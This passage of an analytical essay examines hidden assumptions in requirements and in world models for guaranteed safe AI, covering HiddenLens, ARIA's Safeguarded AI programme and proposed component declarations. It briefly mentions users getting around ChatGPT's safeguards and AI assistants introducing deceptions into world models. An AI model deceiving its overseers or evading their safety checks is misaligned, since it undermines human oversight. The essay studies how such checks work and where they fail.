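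DeVries examines incomplete requirements and feature interactions separately. An incomplete requirement often lacks a condition about the environment, but his work does not test whether such omissions cause interactions. He lists incompleteness caused by feature interactions as a topic for future work.

### Requirements in English

All these methods need a formal model, which most projects don't have. *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) presents a program that uses language models to find hidden assumptions in requirements written in ordinary sentences. The paper defines a requirement's hidden assumptions as everything a competent software architect would have to take as true to implement it correctly, except what the requirement states. The program sorts them into six categories: performance, security, scalability, usability, reliability and domain (for example, laws that apply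 to medical data).

HiddenLens first uses BERT, a small language model, to flag words that seem to leave something unspecified. For each word, a larger model, Llama 3.3, generates a description of what might be unstated, what could go wrong and what to ask. After another program assigns a category, the larger model generates possible answers, and an analyst chooses one or writes another. HiddenLens then inserts the answer into the sentence. For example, "process user requests quickly" might become a requirement to process them within 200 milliseconds with up to 1,000 simultaneous users.

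The data consist of 312 requirements with 847 labelled assumptions, and 15% of the requirements served as the test set. HiddenLens found 78% of the labelled assumptions (recall), and 81% of the assumptions it proposed matched a labelled one (precision). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a search for vague keywords and 0.62 for the larger language model without examples or preselected words.

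These scores are hard to interpret because Singh and colleagues give conflicting accounts of who did the labelling and judging. They call the data manually annotated and report agreement between annotators, but they also describe a program that sends each requirement to a language model and stores the assumptions it returns. They attribute the 0.79 to human evaluation in one place, but elsewhere they count a proposal as correct if its wording overlaps enough with a labelled assumption. If language models wrote the labels, the score mainly measures how closely one model's wording matches another's. Practitioners were also supposed to rate the proposals for relevance, clarity and usefulness, but the paper gives no ratings.

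A more basic problem is that the program doesn't search for hidden assumptions as Singh and colleagues define them. They distinguish a hidden assumption, which is absent from the text, from a vague statement, which is present but imprecise, and they say that no linguistic signal marks a hidden assumption. Yet their program starts with individual words, and most of their examples are vague words such as "quickly", "securely" and "regularly". In the Zave–Jackson scheme, deciding that "quickly" means 200 milliseconds makes a requirement more precise but doesn't describe the environment. One of Singh and colleagues' examples does contain a domain assumption, that an emergency alert can rely on a working network.

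The analyst's review matters because the suggestions can add requirements. In one published result for a hospital, the rewritten text requires nurses to administer medication within two minutes, a limit that wasn't in the original. An analyst who accepts such suggestions too readily will replace an unstated assumption with an invented rule.

There is little independent evidence. Singh and colleagues call HiddenLens the first program designed for this task, and the studies they cite deal with related tasks. They report that Lubos and colleagues (2024), who used language models to check requirements against a quality standard, found most of the problems but also raised many false alarms. They also cite Norheim and colleagues (2024), who warn that public collections contain at most a few thousand requirements, while an industrial specification can contain hundreds of thousands. On the other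 hand, Llama 3.3 is well behind the strongest models of 2026, so its scores don't show what current models could achieve.

### Events that nobody named

The formal methods can combine the events and variables in a model, but they can't add new ones. Suppose the alarm's designer takes the sensor for granted and models only two events, "enter" and "call", with the machine calling after an entry. The property still forbids a call before the first entry, but no environment in this model can cause one. The weakest assumption is therefore that anything may happen, and a tool would certify the alarm for every house, including houses with a fan.

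The model doesn't need a fan event to avoid this mistake. With "move" in the model, the program derives a condition that also applies to curtains, pets and devices not yet invented. Engineers therefore don't have to foresee every cause of a failure, but they do have to include the signal through which those causes act. This is easier because a component has a limited number of inputs, though engineers can still overlook one, especially an unintended one such as heat that affects a circuit.

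The other formal methods have the same limit. Chatterjee and colleagues can restrict only the signals that appear in the specification. EPIcuRus can't discover that ice on the wings matters if the simulation has no ice. Meira-Góes and colleagues add arrows between existing states and label them with existing actions, so their tool can represent a nurse pressing a known key at the wrong time but can't introduce a power cut. Kang (2023) asks, "How do we know what assumptions we are making?" in *Reasoning about the Robustness of Protocols*, a set of slides on protocol security. A calculation can answer that question only in terms the model already contains.

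People and language models can extend that vocabulary. The HAZOP guide word OTHER THAN, applied to "a burglar causes movement", prompts them to ask what else might cause movement. A homeowner may think of the fan, and a language model can produce a long list within seconds, but neither can show that the list is complete. The recall that Singh and colleagues report is measured only against the assumptions in their labelled data, because nobody has a full list of what a requirement depends on.

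An engineer could combine the two approaches by turning the weakest assumption, "no move before the first entry", into a precise question for a language model: what could move in front of this sensor while the house is empty? The engineer could then add each plausible answer to the model of the house and use a model checker to determine whether it leads to a false call. This would catch the fan if the language model mentioned it. If it didn't, the check would succeed, and the engineer couldn't tell this result from that of a house where the alarm works.

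## What should a component in a library of world models declare?

Some AI safety researchers want to check an AI system's effects against a world model, a formal description of how the relevant part of the world behaves. A world model of a power grid or a hospital would be too large for one team to write from scratch, so engineers would probably assemble it from components other people had written. Each component could be accurate by itself and still, like the alarm and the fan, depend on something that another component changes.

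### Guarantees relative to a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine three elements:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, to show how well the system meets the safety specification relative to the world model.

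They argue for this because tests cover only the situations that somebody tries. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results can also go out of date. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without help from its test driver, but its failure rate could rise if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

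The scheme resembles Zave and Jackson's, with the world model as W, the AI system's behaviour as S and the safety specification as R. In both, if W contains a false statement, the system can violate R despite a valid proof. For example, if the world model of a house includes "only people cause movement", the verifier can prove that the AI system never calls the police to an empty house, but a moving ceiling fan can still trigger a call.

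The definition of guaranteed safe AI calls for a world model that covers every future effect that matters to the safety specification, with a conservative margin where feasible. A verifier can't confirm this coverage, because it works only with what the model contains. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want each part of the model labeled with where it applies and how uncertain it is.

They also show how uncertainty about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan proven safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90% if ε is 0.0001 and about 37% if ε is 0.001. But someone has to supply ε, and experience in one setting may not give the right value for another. An engineer who tried a sensor model in a thousand houses without fans would get a tiny ε that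 doesn't apply to a house with a fan.

World models also differ in how much trust they deserve, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank them from 0 to 5. At level 0, nobody has written a model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. At level 1, a trained black box simulates the world. Level 2 uses machine learning to generate causal models, which people can compare with models from the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. At level 4, a proof connects the model to the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the safety specification covers every possible world. One AI system can mix levels, for instance by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. A library would therefore contain components of unequal quality, and anyone combining them would need to know how much to trust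 each one.

### Reusable parts and the ARIA programme

Reuse is part of the economic case for this approach. A developer has to repeat thorough tests for each new AI system, but could check many systems against the same world model and safety specification.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says little about assembling a world model from parts. It suggests combining approximate models as modules, much as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. Such modules describe the same thing at different levels of detail. But the fan and the sensor are different things in the same room, and the danger is that one may affect the other in a way that neither model includes. For AI components without a formal specification, the paper points to work by Sanjit Seshia and colleagues on automatically inferring contracts between the parts of a system.

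The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for tools to write and check world models. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, who planned a modelling language and software, AI systems trained to use them, and applications. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes two of the nine application teams, one of which set out to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on Britain's power grid.

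Dalrymple has since cancelled the programme's plan to train specialised AI models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. ARIA moved the £18 million meant for this work to the tools. ARIA (2026) reported that he had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann by the end of April 2026.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, describes what the programme's tools should do. A common mathematical language should let engineers combine different kinds of models, such as differential equations and probabilistic models, through defined composition operations. A shared database should be able to require a proof before accepting a new entry, and should identify the violated constraint when two versions of a model conflict. By May, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but not all of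 it for applications, which begin with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027. The thesis presents the language and the database as aims, so it gives no evidence of how well the parts of a large world model built with them would work together.

Ammann says that a theorem in this database is guaranteed true only relative to the proof checker and its axioms. "Only people cause movement" would enter the database as an axiom. She expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as machines take over the proofs, and she wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions. The thesis also describes how one team could build on another's verified component, but it doesn't specify what the team that built the component should write down about it.

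### What simulation engineers have learned

Engineers who build simulations have long tried to reuse each other's models. Spiegel, Reynolds and Brogan (2005), in *A Case Study of Model Context for Simulation Composability and Reusability*, tested how hard it is to list the conditions under which even a simple model is valid. Their model describes a smooth sphere falling through a fluid under gravity, buoyancy and drag. They asked nine students and faculty members to list every situation in which someone might reuse the model and get invalid results. The contestants had two weeks and competed for a small prize. Their merged lists contained 29 conditions:

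- 19 concern fixed properties of the sphere, the fluid and the earth, for example that the sphere keeps its shape and the fluid is still;
- 3 concern the sphere's changing speed, for example that it stays well below the speed of sound;
- 7 concern interactions, for example that the sphere doesn't dissolve in the fluid.

The three best contestants found 21, 19 and 16 of the 29 conditions, so even the winner missed more than a quarter. This was an informal contest about one model, so the exact share means little. The list came from the contest itself, and Spiegel and colleagues don't claim that it is complete. Some conditions are far-fetched, such as that the sphere is much larger than the smallest length in physics. Others repeat what the description stated or nearly stated, such as that the sphere is smooth.

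But ordinary uses can violate these conditions. A golf ball has dimples, which change its drag. A cannonball fired at 800 metres per second exceeds the speed of sound and climbs into thinner air, so it violates at least two of the conditions.

Spiegel and colleagues noticed that separate groups tended to write different lists. If the winner and the runner-up missed conditions independently, their combined lists would have missed only about three of the 29 (8 × 10 ÷ 29). They don't report the actual overlap, but their observation is a reason to have several people write such lists separately and then compare them.

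One of the 29 conditions is that the earth, the sphere and the fluid don't interact with anything else. Anyone who combines the model with another has to drop this condition and specify how each pair of object types interacts. Ten types make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Modellers therefore usually write down only the interactions they know about, and the software treats every other pair as having none. Spiegel and colleagues warn that this default can cause problems when someone connects components that haven't been combined before, such as a fan model and a sensor model from different makers.

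The researchers borrow a concept from the simulation theorist Bernard Zeigler. An experimental frame specifies the conditions under which people observe a system or experiment with it. In Zeigler's design, one part of the frame supplies inputs, another checks that the run stays within the required conditions, and a third turns the outputs into the measurements the user wants. The context of a model is the set of all frames in which it is valid. Later researchers developed validity frames, which also record how somebody established that a model is a good enough substitute for a particular real system. Malak and Paredis proposed a related validity description, which gives an upper limit on a model's error under fixed conditions. According to Spiegel and colleagues, it works well if only a few of the conditions may vary.

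The usual formats for exchanging models record less than this. The Functional Mock-up Interface, a standard for moving simulation models between programs, packages each model with a file that lists its variables and can give each one's type, unit, limits and role as an input or output. The file can also suggest a duration and a tolerance for the simulation, but it has no standard field for the outside influences that the modeller ignored. Modelica, a language for describing physical systems by equations, lets authors add assertions that report when a condition fails during a run, but it doesn't require them.

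Wolfram's *FreeBody* documents a model of a falling body from a Modelica library. It lists a world with gravity, a body with mass and inertia, and 73 equations for 73 unknowns. It mentions neither air nor drag, so readers have to work out for themselves that they shouldn't use the model for a feather.

Shared conventions make reuse easier. Sullivan and Knight, whom Spiegel and colleagues cite, quickly built a large program from existing parts that had to conform to common requirements. However, the National Research Council's *Defense Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis* (2006) warns that people who make parts fit together within one narrow domain may claim to have solved the general problem. *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication* (2023), a roadmap for the field, still treated recording a model's context as a research goal. Wilsdorf (2025) has since proposed a formal record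 of a simulation study's objectives, assumptions and sources of information.

### A declaration for a fan and a sensor

These practices and the methods for writing and checking assumptions suggest eight entries for a component's declaration, though no single source proposes all eight.

1. The phenomena that the component's variables stand for, with their units and their meaning in the world.
2. The variables that the component changes and those that it only observes.
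3. The range of conditions in which the component is valid, as in an experimental frame.
4. The variables that the author takes to be changed by nothing else, as in a closure axiom.
5. What the component expects of other components, as in the assumption of a contract.
6. The time scale and an upper limit on the error.
7. The evidence for all this, with its date and circumstances.
8. A monitor for each assumption, or a statement that nobody knows how to monitor it.

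The table fills in the entries for two components of a room model. The numbers are invented.

| Entry | Motion sensor | Ceiling fan |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomena | Motion: a visible object in the room moves. Signal: the sensor's output is on. | Temperature: of the air at head height, in °C. Running: the blades turn. Motion: as for the sensor. |
| Changes | Signal | Running, motion |
| Observes | Motion | Temperature |
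| Valid range | 10 to 35 °C | 15 to 40 °C |
| Changed by nothing else | Only people cause motion | Only the thermostat switches the fan |
| Expects of others | Nothing blocks the sensor's view | The thermometer is accurate to 1 °C |
| Time scale and error | Signal follows motion within 1 second; at most 1 movement in 100 goes undetected | Model updates once a minute; at most 1 update in 100 is wrong |
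| Evidence | No misses in 400 trials, in rooms without fans, March 2025 | 1,000 correct updates in a laboratory, June 2024 |
| Monitors | A door contact reports any signal in a room that nobody has entered; a weekly test shows whether the view is clear | A current meter shows whether the fan runs as predicted; a second thermometer checks the first |

A program can compare the two columns. The range check succeeds with a restriction, because the two components' valid ranges overlap only between 15 and 35 °C. On a 38 °C day, the fan model still applies but the sensor model doesn't.

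The sensor's author claims under "changed by nothing else" that only people cause motion, but the fan's author lists motion under "changes". The check that fails compares these two entries. Unlike a refinement check between contracts, it can find the conflict without a description of what the owner wants.

The entries for timing and evidence also affect what the engineer can do next. Suppose she ignores the sensor whenever the fan model predicts that the fan is running. The model updates once a minute, while the sensor reacts within a second, so a false signal could get through for almost a minute after the fan starts. The evidence entry lists no misses in 400 independent trials, which puts the rate of undetected movements below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. But those trials took place in rooms without fans, so they don't show how often the sensor detects a person while a fan is running.

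The check fails only if the fan's author listed motion. An author who thinks of a fan as something that cools people might list only "running", and the check would then find no conflict. The library can reduce this risk by asking each new component's author a question such as "Does your component change motion?" for every variable that an existing component requires others not to change. The author should answer "yes", "no" or "not known", and a missing answer should block the composition instead of counting as "no". If 100 components have such requirements, covering 60 different variables, the new component's author has to answer 60 questions. Specifying how the new component interacts with each existing one would take 100 separate statements about components that most authors know less well than their own.

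The questions work only if everybody uses the same terms. If one author writes "rotation of the blades" and another writes "motion in the room", somebody has to record that turning blades are a kind of motion. The terms also have to be precise. Under the definition in the table, a wall clock model would conflict with the sensor model because the clock's hands move visibly, although the sensor would never detect them. The questions can still miss indirect effects. If the fan blows a curtain and the library has no curtain model, nobody has to declare the curtain's movement. The first warning may then come from the door contact, after the sensor has sent a false signal, and the contact couldn't show whether the cause was the curtain or a burglar who had climbed through the window.

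### Can a world model be complete enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model of anything physical. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (early 2025) replies to them and quotes Andrew Dickson, who argues that proofs will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. In his example, engineers could guarantee that a Mars lander's software had no errors of a certain kind, but not that the lander would land safely or that every transistor in its computer would work.

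Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. It doesn't have to predict a temperature if it can correctly state that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. She wants a sound overapproximation, a model that allows everything the real system might do and perhaps some things it never does. For example, to show that a virus can't infect people, a biologist could check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus in, the virus is harmless in this respect. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that may be acceptable.

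Cautious assumptions are a bigger problem for the motion sensor. A modeller who has never heard of fans can still allow for them by assuming that anything in the room may move at any time. This model is sound, but it makes it impossible to prove that a signal means a burglar, so no alarm based on the sensor could pass verification. Adding the assumption that only people cause motion makes the proof possible but makes the model false in some houses. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who took part in the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, makes this kind of objection in a comment on Ammann's reply. He dismisses the idea that sound approximations can be both feasible and useful.

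Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a more cautious controller if observations depart from the model. She mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. Its engineers represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, without a proven limit on the error, and a monitor could detect when this approximation failed. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but thinks it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed in the guarantee. He is right that "guarantee" is too strong a word, but a monitor isn't redundant, because a proof only establishes what follows from the world model and the monitor tests whether the world still matches that model.

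The cautious controller also needs a world model. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car example, the backup system's model makes weaker assumptions than the main one. This helps only if those weaker assumptions still hold when the main model fails. A backup controller for the house that also relied on the motion sensor would be just as likely to call the police.

Defenders also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. But it makes explicit only the assumptions somebody thought to include, and the falling-body contest suggests that capable people overlook many even when looking for them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. But such a system might have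 an accurate model that no human could read. It would also only need to predict what mattered to its plan, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every relevant kind of harm.

Both sides agree that the approach suits some fields better than others. Ammann recommends it for fields with solid science, such as managing power grids, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of AI in general to argue that it is important. He also called it "vaporware", a product that is announced but never delivered.

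For software, at least, that label is out of date. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof about code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents first wrote a formal model of the processor's instructions, its memory and the operating system's processes, which is a world model for a piece of software. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* says the work took four weeks and covered only parts of the protocol, not the whole app. The result doesn't settle the dispute about physical systems. Manufacturers design processors to match a detailed manual, but nobody has written a manual for everything that can move in a house.

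### Who reads the declarations?

A complete declaration is useless if nobody reads it. The reviewers of Ariane 5 missed the unprotected variable partly because there was so much documentation. If each of 50 components came with 29 conditions, as the falling body does, a user would face 1,450 statements. Spiegel and colleagues suggest stating some conditions once for a whole library, and their example covers the four about the uncertainty principle, Brownian motion, and special and general relativity. Stating those four once would reduce the total only to 1,254.

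A program that read every entry and showed people only the conflicts and the unanswered questions would help more. In the room model, the engineer would see one conflict, one narrowed temperature range and the expectations that no component meets, such as a clear view for the sensor. Someone would still have to judge whether the entries are true, because a program can't determine that by comparing them with each other.

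The descriptions must also match the component they describe. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) covers a program that proves which language model produced a given reply. FlashProve exists as a paper, a set of formal statements and running code, and its developers don't promise that all three agree. Someone has to check by going through the formal statements by hand, and the developers provide an interactive viewer for this. A component in a library would likewise have a declaration, a formal model and a real device, and any two of them could stop matching after an update. The date in the evidence entry at least shows which version somebody tested.

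AI systems will probably write many of the components. ARIA plans assistants that help people write and review world models, and Ammann warns against automating the job completely, because the models would then contain whatever errors or deceptions the AI introduced. AI assistance makes a long declaration easy to write, so authors have less reason to skip it, but the people who check the declarations can't speed up as much.

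The Signal project shows one way to divide the work between people and agents. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of formal text. According to ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet, human experts reviewed every specification, while the agents audited the proofs and marked passages for a person to recheck. Tom's Hardware puts the marked share at one percent. If this refers to the 5.3 million lines about the processor's instructions, people had 53,000 marked lines to recheck.

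Proofs suit this arrangement because a small, trusted program can check the other 99%, but no such program exists for assumptions about the world. An agent that marks only what it finds doubtful won't mark "only people cause motion" unless it has thought of an exception, in which case it could have written the exception down. Reviewers of a declaration therefore can't rely on the author's doubts, whether the author is a person or a machine.

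The DeepMind team also tested its system on versions of the code with known, long-fixed bugs, and the system showed that they were unsafe. A library's managers could test declarations in the same way. They could delete "motion" from the fan's entry, or delete from the sensor's entry the claim that only people cause motion, and see whether a reviewer or another AI system noticed the gap before the components were used together. The test would be most informative if the reviewer did not come from the same model family as the author, because two copies of one AI model may well overlook the same conditions. Separate groups in the falling-body contest overlooked different ones.
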